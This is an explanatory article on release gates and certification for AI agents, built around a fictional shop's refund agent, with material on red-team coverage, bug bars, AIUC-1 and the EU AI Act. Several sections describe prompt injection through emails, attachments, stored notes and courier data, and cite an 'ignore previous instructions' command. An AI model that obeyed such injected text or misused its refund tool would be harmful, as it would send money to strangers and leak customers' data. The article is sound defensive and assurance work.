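# Release gates for AI agents: certification, red-team findings and when to block activation

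## What a release gate for an AI agent is

A release gate is a decision point that a version of an AI agent must pass before activation. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions, together with its instructions, permissions and memory. Activation is the moment the agent receives live credentials or access to real systems, whether or not the public can use it. A pilot with ten employees therefore counts as an activation if the agent can spend real money, while a public demonstration on made-up accounts does not.

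Organisations put a gate at this point because an agent's failures have direct effects. If an agent with a payment tool follows a bad instruction, it sends money out of the account, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad paragraph for someone to read.

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refunds. Its refund agent reads customer emails, looks up orders, updates customer records and issues refunds of up to $200 without approval. (The shop and the agent are fictional, and all figures about them are illustrative.) Anyone who knows the shop's email address can write to the agent, so strangers supply much of the text that the model reads, and that text can lead the model to issue a refund.

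### Defects, certificates and two kinds of review

Before activation, a red team attacks the agent. A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. It looks for defects, which are reproducible behaviours or missing safeguards that break a stated requirement. For example, if the shop requires that a refund go only to the customer who placed the order, it is a defect if a tester can repeatedly obtain a refund on somebody else's order. The definition depends heavily on the requirements, because a harm that nobody thought to forbid does not count as a defect.

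Each defect gets a severity (critical, high, medium or low) according to the harm it allows and how easily someone can trigger it. An open defect is a blocker if its severity prevents activation under the gate's rule.

A certificate is a dated statement that a named agent version met stated requirements within a stated scope. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate of this kind. Its scope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the rules that must hold in every run and how independently it may act. In the paper's example, a financial compliance agent may file a report of suspicious activity but may not approve a loan. A certificate applies only to the version and scope it names, so one issued for the refund agent with a $200 limit is not evidence about the same agent with a $2,000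 limit.

A release gate in the strict sense, or hard gate, automatically blocks an agent's activation when a stated condition fails, regardless of its other scores. Many organisations instead use an advisory review, in which experts test the agent and write up their findings, but the launch can go ahead whatever they found. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* recommends a binding requirement because some teams otherwise skip red-team tests. Under its process, developers submit their results to a security review team, and a finding above the severity threshold keeps the agent out of production until the developers have fixed it and rerun the scan.

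The clause about other scores is the most important because an excellent average can hide a serious failure. The refund agent might answer 98% of ordinary emails well and still have a flaw that lets a stranger reliably collect $200 at a time. Advisory review is still useful alongside the hard gate because an experienced reviewer can notice a problem that none of the written conditions cover.

### The two errors

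A gate can let an unsafe agent through, and it can block a safe one.

Tuan and Sanyal report a case that came close to the first error. Their agent screened new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese commercial bank. It ran in shadow mode, which normally means that nobody acts on the output. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation gate then traced the misses to a name-conversion rule that dropped Vietnamese diacritics. Under Vietnamese law, the bank is liable for such a miss, not the vendor. This is a single anecdote from researchers who are proposing their own gate, but it shows how a small configuration fault can be invisible in most cases and still cause a failure in the one function that mattered legally.

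Blocking a safe agent does less harm per incident than letting an unsafe one through, and it is much easier to notice. Customers wait longer for refunds, the product team loses weeks, and after a few such blocks people start looking for ways around the gate. An unsafe agent that passes may run for months before anyone discovers the harm. Complaints about a gate will therefore come mostly from people whose agents it has blocked, and are a poor guide to whether its threshold is right.

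With the same evidence, a stricter release rule lets through fewer unsafe agents but blocks more safe ones. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, and good evidence about agents is unusually hard to get.

### Why agents are harder to gate than ordinary software

Conventional software testing assumes that the same input produces the same output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain that this fails for agents because language models generate text with an element of chance, so an agent can pass a test and then fail it although nobody has changed anything. Suppose an attack on the refund agent works on 2% of independent attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power 20) of never seeing it work. After 150 tries that chance falls to about 5%. For an agent, a "reproducible" defect therefore has to mean one that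 recurs at some measurable rate, and a single clean run is weak evidence that the defect is absent.

Testers also lack a single right answer to compare against. Two replies to the same complaint can differ in every sentence and both be fine, so the check must tolerate enough variation to pass safe agents and still be strict enough to block unsafe ones. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures don't appear in the final reply and are visible only in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The refund agent could open six other customers' records and still send a polite, correct answer. Trajectories are also long, often more than 40 steps for agents that resolve issues in software projects, and a misreading at the start may not surface until the end.

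Attacks on agents are written in ordinary language. In a conventional program, developers can usually keep commands separate from data, so code typed into a name field is still treated as a name. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a customer's email as the same kind of text. An attacker can therefore use material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft (2026), in an account of how AI strains its secure development process, gives the example of a command to ignore previous instructions and do something else. The attacker needs no programming skill and can rephrase the command without limit, so a list of forbidden phrases will not stop the attack. Microsoft also counts plugins, retrieved documents, stored memory, model updates and connections to outside services as entry points for unsafe input.

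A new model, a reworded prompt, an extra tool or a new set of documents can each change what an agent does, and Microsoft warns that such updates outpace traditional review. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who modifies approved aircraft software analyses the impact of the change to determine what needs verifying again. This analysis is much less dependable for an agent, because nobody can tell from one altered sentence in a prompt which behaviours it will affect. The change may also come from outside, as when a supplier updates the model. A certificate therefore names a version and also needs an expiry date.

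Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests addressed security, performance, privacy, resilience or similar requirements. Companies that handle payments may well do better, but they too lack an accepted measure of when testing is sufficient. Huo and colleagues found teams relying on project-specific judgement. A company whose gate requires sufficient coverage therefore has to define how much is sufficient, where coverage is the share of the relevant combinations of attack, entry point, tool and harm that the tests exercised.

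### The bug bar

Blocking releases based on the severity of known flaws is a practice older than AI agents. Since 2004, Microsoft has required its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security activities for software teams, across the company. One element is the "bug bar", which lists the severities of bug that a product may not have at release. In its white paper on the process, Microsoft (2010) gives the example of a bar that allows no known vulnerabilities rated "critical" or "important" when the application ships. Microsoft writes that the bar, "once set, should never be relaxed", because people inside the organisation are unlikely to understand a moving target.

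Before Microsoft adopted a security bug bar, its staff scored each security bug from 1 to 10 on five factors, such as potential damage and ease of exploitation, and averaged the scores (Sullivan, 2010, *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*). Sullivan imagines a developer and a tester who rate the same flaw in an administration page. The developer's average is 3.8 and the tester's is 10. Their damage scores are 5 and 10, even though they give the same reason. If the developer had found the flaw first, the team might well have shipped it, though it would certainly have fixed the flaw on the tester's rating. With the bug bar, the person filing the bug records what kind of effect it has and who can cause it, then looks up the severity in a table. Staff may raise that severity but not lower it. A close release date makes no difference, because an attacker will exploit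 the flaw regardless.

Even so, the bar was never absolute. A security advisor from outside the project team had to certify each release, and a team that could not agree with the advisor could take the matter to executive management. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter of its 2012 process guidance, barred known vulnerabilities of all four grades, down to "low", but let the advisor grant exceptions.

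The wording has since softened in another way. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* gives the example of requiring teams to fix critical and important vulnerabilities within a set time frame, which is weaker than requiring that software have none at release. A repair deadline may suit software that ships every day, but the 2010 wording is the better model for an agent that can move money, because an attacker needs the defect to stay open for only an afternoon. Microsoft has also extended the bar to AI with a supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) for grading security problems in machine-learning systems.

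A bug bar has one large loophole. "No known critical vulnerabilities" is easiest to achieve by not looking for any.

### Evidence in proportion to harm

Safety-critical industries set how much checking a developer must do, and they require more when the possible harm is greater.

| Standard | Field | Levels, from least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E, D, C, B, A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft, crew and passengers |
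| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | A, B, C | The injury that could still follow after safeguards outside the software |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | A, B, C, D | How severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can control it |

In aviation, the requirements increase sharply with the severity of a possible failure. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft. It has 26 for level D, where a failure would be minor, and none for level E. Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the objectives at level A and two at level D. Under the FAA's 2017 guidance, which accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, developers are to satisfy every objective for their level, so a strong result on one does not make up for a gap in another. In the automotive standard, the level likewise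 determines which system, hardware and software measures developers need, according to DNV's *Functional safety for road vehicles*.

The number of levels is a choice. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to reduce the three medical classes to two by merging B and C. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October, still lists the new edition as a draft, so manufacturers continue to use three classes.

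Aviation also has a counterpart to the bug bar. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) covers problems that remain open when a manufacturer seeks approval. It classes a problem as "significant" if it could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or could affect compliance with operating rules. The manufacturer should resolve such a problem before approval unless a mitigation or justification makes its effect on safety acceptable. Aviation therefore combines a required amount of evidence with a rule about open defects, and a gate for agents needs both.

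A release gate for an AI agent cannot simply follow the aviation standard, DO-178C, under which developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check those lines. No line of code in the refund agent's model implements the requirement to refund only the customer who placed the order, so most of the evidence has to come from observing the agent under attack. Tuan and Sanyal find no equivalent standard for enterprise agents in regulated industries, so each organisation has to set its own levels and its own threshold for release.

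### From setting a level to activation

For the refund agent, the work runs in this order:

1. The shop sets a certification level, which is the amount of evidence it requires given what the agent is permitted to do, and names the people who may certify.
2. It decides what the red team must cover, and the red team attacks the agent.
3. Reviewers grade each defect.
4. The shop applies its blocking rule to the open defects. It should have written the rule before testing began, as Microsoft advised for the bug bar, because people who already know the findings will be tempted to write a rule that lets them pass.
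5. Developers fix the blockers, and testers attack the fixed version again.
6. The certifier issues a certificate for that version, with an expiry date.
7. The system that hands out credentials looks for a valid certificate and refuses if it finds none.
8. The agent receives live access to the inbox, the order database, the customer records and the refund tool. This is activation.

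## Choosing the certification level and who may certify

An organisation should choose the certification level before it knows how well the agent behaves, based on the worst the agent could do with the access it will have. Good test results do not change the level, so an agent that can empty a bank account needs a lot of evidence behind it even if it has never made a mistake in a demonstration.

*Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), contains a good list of what to look at. AIUC is a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, and it wrote the document for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The list includes the financial actions an agent can start, their maximum value and speed, the number and sensitivity of the records it can open, the outsiders it can contact, and the time staff would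 need to detect and reverse a mistake. AIUC advises the Board against universal numerical thresholds, which is sensible for a body that deals with both large banks and small payment firms. A single company does need numbers, because without them two managers could both follow the rules and still put the same agent on different levels.

### Setting the level from what the agent can do

The shop with the refund agent uses three levels, which it calls basic, standard and strict.

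| | Basic | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads and drafts only | Changes records or moves money, with at most $50,000 at risk before someone steps in | Changes other people's access, or puts more than $50,000 at risk |
| Data | Public or made up | Names, addresses and orders | Card numbers, health data or bulk exports |
| Autonomy | A person approves what it does | Acts alone within limits and passes doubtful cases to a person | Acts alone throughout and reports afterwards |
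| Reversibility | Staff can undo everything | Some actions are final, but none costs more than $1,000 | A single final action can cost more than $1,000 |

The strictest answer in any row sets the level for the whole agent. Averaging the rows would repeat the fault in Microsoft's old severity scores, since three harmless answers could offset a dangerous one.

To find the money at risk, the shop multiplies the $200 limit per refund by the number of refunds its payment system will process in an hour and the number of hours before somebody would step in. The system handles up to 30 refunds an hour, and nobody looks at them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An attacker who took control of the agent at 10 p.m. could collect $200 × 30 × 8 = $48,000 by morning. People in the shop will tend to think of the risk as $200 because that is the number in the agent's description.

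The agent also reads names, addresses and orders. It acts alone within its limit and hands doubtful cases to an employee. The shop can rarely recover a refund sent to a stranger, but each one costs at most $200. The refund agent rates standard on every row, so it needs standard certification.

"Permissions" here means whatever the agent's credentials allow. If the key that issues refunds can also change a supplier's bank details, the agent has that permission too, even if its instructions forbid it. An attacker who controls the agent can ignore the instructions and use the key to change those details.

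The level applies to the whole configured system. AIUC would have assessors examine the agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory, tools, permissions and approval points, along with any other agents it can delegate to. It argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is under control. A safety evaluation from the model's developer does not cover any of the shop's own choices, such as the $200 limit.

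### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal's pre-deployment framework describes the same kind of information more formally. Their "operational envelope" is the space within which a certifier has approved an agent to operate. It has five components, E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩, which for the refund agent might look like this:

| Component | What it fixes | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | The actions the agent may take | Read customer emails, look up orders, update customer records, refund up to $200 |
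| Σ, domain | The subjects it may reason about | Orders, deliveries and returns |
| Φ, safety properties | What must hold in every run | A refund goes only to the customer who placed the order |
| Γ, governance rules | The regulations that bind its decisions | Consumer and data-protection law |
| Λ, autonomy | How independently it may act | L2 |

Λ takes one of four values. At L0 ("suggest"), the agent recommends a refund and an employee approves each action before it happens. At L1 ("plan"), the agent breaks the task into steps and the employee approves the whole plan. At L2 ("execute"), the agent acts by itself within its boundaries and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 ("delegate"), the agent acts entirely alone inside the envelope and reports afterwards.

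L2's weak point is that it relies on the agent's own confidence. Someone who sends the refund agent a forged delivery complaint will make it look as ordinary as possible, and an agent that accepts it as genuine has no reason to escalate. The escalation rule mainly catches honest requests that are unclear, so the shop also needs fixed limits that apply however confident the agent is.

In Tuan and Sanyal's definition, a run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action belongs to Π, the subject matter lies within Σ, and all the rules in Φ and Γ hold. One bad step makes the whole run non-compliant, which is the right standard for an agent with a payment tool. But the definition leaves out Λ, so an L2 agent that should have escalated a case and didn't can still produce a compliant run, unless that failure also breaks another rule. An organisation that adopts the envelope should add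 the duty to escalate to Φ as a separate safety property.

The authors also require stricter tests as autonomy rises. If S(Λ) is the set of test scenarios for an autonomy level and θ(Λ) is the pass mark, then for any level j above level i:

|S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ)

An L2 agent faces more scenarios than an L1 agent and has to pass a larger share of them. Tuan and Sanyal present this as an axiom of their design and leave each organisation to set the numbers. Their pilot compared ways of writing test scenarios. It did not examine whether stricter tests at higher levels keep more dangerous agents out, so the rule rests on its plausibility and the example of industries such as aviation.

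I would expect most organisations to find the rule too narrow, since it looks only at autonomy.

Two L2 agents, one with a limit of $200 and the other $200,000, could face identical tests under it, so the shop's table treats autonomy as one row of four. Tuan and Sanyal do consider the cost of failure elsewhere, when they discuss how to choose between verification methods, from simulation to mathematical proof.

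They derive the envelope from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. For instance, the agent's permissions come from the approval authority attached to its job role. This saves work and keeps the envelope consistent with the tests, which come from the same ontology. But the authors acknowledge that a regulation missing from the ontology will also be missing from the envelope and the tests. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform behind the framework, an interest the paper discloses.

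The certification level is harder to set for a team of agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read records. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, but together they can. Tuan and Sanyal suggest, as a direction for future work, defining a team's envelope as the intersection of its agents' envelopes. In this example the intersection is empty, so it understates what the team can do. To set a level, the shop should combine the agents' permissions and rate the team as a single agent.

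The idea that somebody should validate an agent before deployment has broad support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "validated deployment" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list also includes human oversight and least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task needs. The envelope combines these in one specification, where Π limits access and Λ sets the amount of oversight. The Consensus treats them separately and spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure.

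The envelope is the more practical of the two for a release gate, since a certifier can check an agent against it line by line. But shared responsibility limits what any certifier can promise. The shop can test how its agent handles a hostile email, but it cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the practices and evidence behind their principles vary considerably in maturity, and they single out multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research.

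### Raising the refund limit to $5,000

Suppose the shop starts selling furniture and wants the agent to issue refunds of up to $5,000. At the same speed, the money at risk overnight becomes $5,000 × 30 × 8 = $1.2 million. A single mistaken refund can also now cost more than $1,000, so two rows of the table move to strict, and the agent needs strict certification. Its autonomy is still L2, so a rule based on autonomy alone would not have raised the certification level.

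One successful email is also worth 25 times as much to an attacker as before, so the attacker can justify spending far longer preparing it. That extra preparation and the larger loss if an attack succeeds are both reasons to require more attack attempts at the strict level.

The shop could avoid the strict level by changing the permission. If an employee has to approve every refund above $200, the agent can send out at most $48,000 overnight by itself, and it stays at the standard level. A nightly cap of $40,000 on all refunds would also bring the money at risk back under the threshold, but it would be less effective because the agent could still send a stranger $5,000 in one irreversible payment.

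Tuan and Sanyal object that approval creates bottlenecks and shifts the burden of checking to reviewers who may lack the expertise. An employee who approves 150 refunds a day from the agent's own summaries adds very little, because an agent that has accepted a forged complaint as real will summarise it convincingly. The shop should count approval in the table only if the employee sees the original order and email and has time to read them.

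### Three possible certifiers

The team that built the agent knows it best and can certify it fastest, often testing a reworded prompt the same afternoon. But the team is likely to repeat its own oversights. Developers who didn't think of forwarded emails when they wrote the instructions will probably not think of them when they write the tests. They also want to launch. Letting them certify their own agent may be acceptable if it only drafts replies and a person reads everything before it goes out.

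An independent internal team knows less about the agent than the team that built it, but is more likely to give an unwelcome answer. AIUC describes an arrangement common in finance. The agent's owner presents its purpose, controls and test results. A function separate from development then challenges the risk classification, test plan and thresholds, and internal audit checks whether the whole process works. Challenging the classification may be the most valuable part, because a team that chooses its own agent's level can avoid most later scrutiny by choosing a low one. The independent team also has to report to someone who won't be hurt by a delayed launch.

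An outside certifier is free of the organisation's internal politics and may have seen the same attack succeed at other companies. AIUC recommends considering one when the organisation lacks independence or expertise, when the agent has substantial autonomy or authority, or when the deployment affects critical operations. These conditions are reasonable, though AIUC sells this kind of assurance and stands to benefit from the advice. Outside certifiers have less time with the agent, depend on the evidence the client provides, and usually take their fee from the company they are judging.

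The aviation standard DO-178C handles the choice by degrees, requiring more independent checks at the higher levels. The shop can do something similar:

- **Basic:** the building team certifies.
- **Standard:** someone outside the building team certifies. In a small shop this could be the head of finance, with a freelance tester running the attacks.
- **Strict:** an outside body tests the agent, and a named executive signs the certificate.

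The executive's signature matters because an outside body can supply evidence but should not make the decision. In AIUC's hypothetical example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund, the institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier can decide for it.

Independence also matters when the grader is a language model. In Tuan and Sanyal's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the test scenarios and judged them. Tuan and Sanyal repeated the experiment with two other models as writers but kept the same judge, and they accept that it may still favour its own output. Tuan also designed both the ontology and the checklist they used to measure it. Bengio and colleagues say that the leading AI developers increasingly use AI for safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to verify the oversight itself. A certifier who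 relies on an AI grader should at least choose one that runs on a different model from the agent's and have people regrade a sample.

### AIUC-1, an outside standard for agents

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser gives an overview in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC promotes it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", after the widely used audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, applies to the organisation's management system, not to the behaviour of individual agents.

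AIUC tests the agent, and a separate firm audits the evidence. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers to audit a company's policies, processes and operational controls under the scheme. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the certification process, which typically takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC then collects policies and technical documents and works with the company to close any gaps. Next it attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful outputs. Finally, the auditor decides whether the evidence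 conforms to the standard.

Several of the controls would suit the refund agent well. In its example of the unauthorised refund, AIUC cites evidence that the agent can call only approved tools (control D003.1), that it has rate or transaction limits (D003.2) and that the company logs the agent's tool calls (D003.3). Human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4) is a supplemental control. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope (D004.1). These controls closely match the permissions row of the shop's table.

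#### Testing before deployment

The requirement closest to a release gate is C002, "Conduct pre-deployment testing". In a third-party copy on myctrl.tools, it is mandatory and has a 12-month frequency. The company must test the system internally before deployment, assess the risk of the problems it finds and get approval from designated, accountable people. Typical evidence includes test results with severity ratings, mitigation decisions and sign-offs with reasons.

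C002 therefore leaves pre-deployment testing to the company itself. The copy also lists an automated deployment gate, such as a software pipeline that blocks an agent's release until the tests pass, under supplemental controls that a company "may" include. A company could apparently satisfy C002 with a well-documented advisory review.

AIUC's own tests may come after activation, since Schellman describes them as evaluating the system's performance in production. The accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews its staff by voice to record their expertise, and CFO Dive described the agent as already in use across the firm. An organisation that wants to use AIUC-1 as a release gate has to withhold live credentials itself until the agent is certified. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risk.

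#### Validity and revisions

The audit is annual, so a certificate lasts 12 months in practice. AIUC also repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions every week could make a dozen changes between two retests. Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but the company still needs its own rule for what to do after each change.

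AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a customer-service AI company. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that the 15 April 2026 revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, with more attention to approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and third-party monitoring. Two certificates issued six months apart may therefore rest on noticeably different requirements. AIUC recommends that an assurance record state the version of the criteria.

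#### Open critical and high findings

A buyer who wants to use AIUC-1 in a release gate needs to know whether an agent can be certified with a critical or high defect still open. AIUC's answers to the Financial Stability Board on sound practices and case studies call for a record of findings, severity, remediation, retests and exceptions, and for an assurance record that lists "open findings and conditions", but they do not specify a severity that rules out approval. The copy of C002 does not specify one either. Schellman describes a stage for closing gaps before the technical tests but gives no rule for serious defects found during those tests.

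Auditors may routinely refuse to certify an agent with an open critical or high defect, but without a written rule, a buyer should not treat the certificate as proof that none is open. The buyer should ask for the list of findings and their current status. The shop's own blocking rule has to apply whether or not the agent holds the certificate.

#### The arrangement with the AICPA

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which governs SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they are offering what they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is still in a pilot, and the AICPA's magazine, the Journal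 of Accountancy, expects the full launch in early 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, had already added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry in June 2026.

These endorsements will probably make the certificate more common in purchasing. They say little so far about how strict it is.

### The case against AIUC-1, and AIUC's reply

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody has tested controls specific to agents, but he has three structural concerns, the first of which is scope. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor could get a certificate for a version that answers questions and then sell one that issues refunds. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, describing an agent as software that pursues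 a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Adding that definition to the standard would help a little, but the vendor would still choose which tools to include.

Second, the vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser reports that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The partnership with the AICPA does not obviously solve this, because he saw the problem in the SOC 2 market.

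Zeltser regards the third concern as the most consequential. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, sees conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman's account of the process adds another conflict, because AIUC helps the company fix its gaps and then tests whether the fixes are good enough. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, which separates the audit from the consulting, but AIUC still does both the consulting and the testing.

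AIUC's founders reply that insuring the agents they certify makes them stricter. If a certified agent causes an insured loss, AIUC pays for it, whereas a rating agency lost nothing directly when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. This is a serious argument, because liability for losses gives AIUC a motive to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks.

The incentive that insurance gives AIUC has limits, because an insurer can charge for risk as well as refuse it. If a vendor pays a $100,000 premium for an agent with expected losses of $60,000, AIUC profits from insuring an agent that is likely to hurt somebody. The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy covers. A customer whose address leaks may suffer a harm that never becomes a claim, and AIUC has no claims to pay if a certified vendor buys no insurance. AIUC collects its fees immediately, while claims may take years. The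 argument would be much stronger if AIUC published the losses on certified agents alongside those on comparable uncertified ones.

Some vendors already treat AIUC-1's status as settled. Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to auditors, called it "the world's reference standard" when announcing its own certificate. Zeltser thinks the word "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority, because no external body accredits the scheme.

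A buyer can check the certificate against the agent on offer. Zeltser recommends identifying the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He would also look closely at the tests behind the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some controls. If the shop bought its refund agent from a certified vendor and connected it to a payment tool with a $5,000 limit, the shop would need to find out whether the vendor's audit had included any payment tool.

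### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and Article 43 sets out who performs it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their provider needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for those products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

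For many high-risk systems, European law lets the company that builds the system certify it, although the company may still use a separate internal team. Article 44 limits the certificates that notified bodies issue to four years for the listed uses and five years for regulated products, with extensions after a reassessment. The body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time. A company that assesses itself receives no such certificate, so these limits don't apply to it. Four years is a long time for an agent whose model may change several times a year, so an organisation should treat it as a legal maximum.

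The original Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A provider should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act, since guides from different years give different dates.

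Refunds are not among the listed uses, so the shop's agent would not normally need a conformity assessment. That could change if the shop offered payment by instalments and let the agent judge whether a customer was creditworthy.

Vietnam's AI law, No. 134/2025/QH15, took effect in March 2026. Tuan and Sanyal report that it classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and gives financial services a grace period until September 2027. They say verification before deployment is legally required there, and they expect their own platform to support the required conformity assessment. Tuan has a stake in that platform, so a bank should check its duties in the law itself. The shop's refund agent is not a banking or insurance system, but a Vietnamese bank that used a similar agent to settle disputed card payments would have to plan for the 2027 deadline.

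## Deciding what the red team must cover

A red team may report no critical findings because the agent is safe or because the team didn't try very hard. Suppose a freelance tester spends an afternoon sending the refund agent 20 emails asking for somebody else's refund, and none of them works. The shop learns how the agent handles those 20 emails, but not whether the 200th would have worked, or whether an attack could succeed through attachments or notes left in customer records.

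The shop decides in advance what the red team has to try, and makes that list a condition of the gate. For each item, the testers record the number of attempts, who or what made them, and how many succeeded. Any untested item counts against the agent.

### The coverage table

An attack on an agent needs an entry point, an attacker, a tool to misuse and a harm to cause. The shop's table lists entry points and attackers in its rows, and tools and harms in its columns.

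| Entry point | Attacker | Refund tool: money for someone who isn't owed it | Order lookup: a leak of another customer's data | Record update: a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | A stranger | Required | Required | Required |
| Email text | A real customer who lies about a delivery | Required | Required | Required |
| Attachment or forwarded message | A stranger | Required | Required | Required |
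| Note stored in a customer's record | A stranger, through an earlier email | Required | Required | Required |
| Delivery data from the courier | Someone who has broken into the courier's system | Required | Optional | Optional |
| The agent's own instructions | An employee who can edit them | Required | Optional | Optional |

A cell is required if the attack could move money directly or if anyone can attempt it by email. That makes 14 of the 18 cells required. The attacks in the other four need a break-in or a dishonest employee, so the red team tests them if it has time.

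Filling in the table has exposed a gap in the shop's rule that refunds go only to the person who ordered. A customer who lies about a missing parcel did place the order, so refunding that customer doesn't break the rule. The red team could therefore get refunds this way repeatedly and have no defect to report. The shop needs another requirement, perhaps that the agent refunds a missing parcel only when the courier's data show no delivery. That would make the courier's data a more attractive target for attackers.

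People who write such a table from memory will list the attacks they already know, so it helps to check it against a public catalogue. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks and names a real incident for six of them. The shop records what it did with each risk.

| OWASP risk | Treatment for the refund agent |
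|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | The email and attachment rows |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The three tool columns |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A separate check of what each credential permits |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The courier row |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Left out, because the agent can't run code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | The row for stored notes |
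| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Left out, because the agent works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | The record column, because later refunds rely on the record |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A new column if staff start approving larger refunds from the agent's summaries |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Ordinary emails with no attacker, after which testers read the full trajectory |

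The reasons for leaving a risk out matter as much as the rows. If a developer later gives the agent a tool that runs code, the reason for omitting ASI05 is no longer true, and anyone reading the table can see that it needs a row for that risk.

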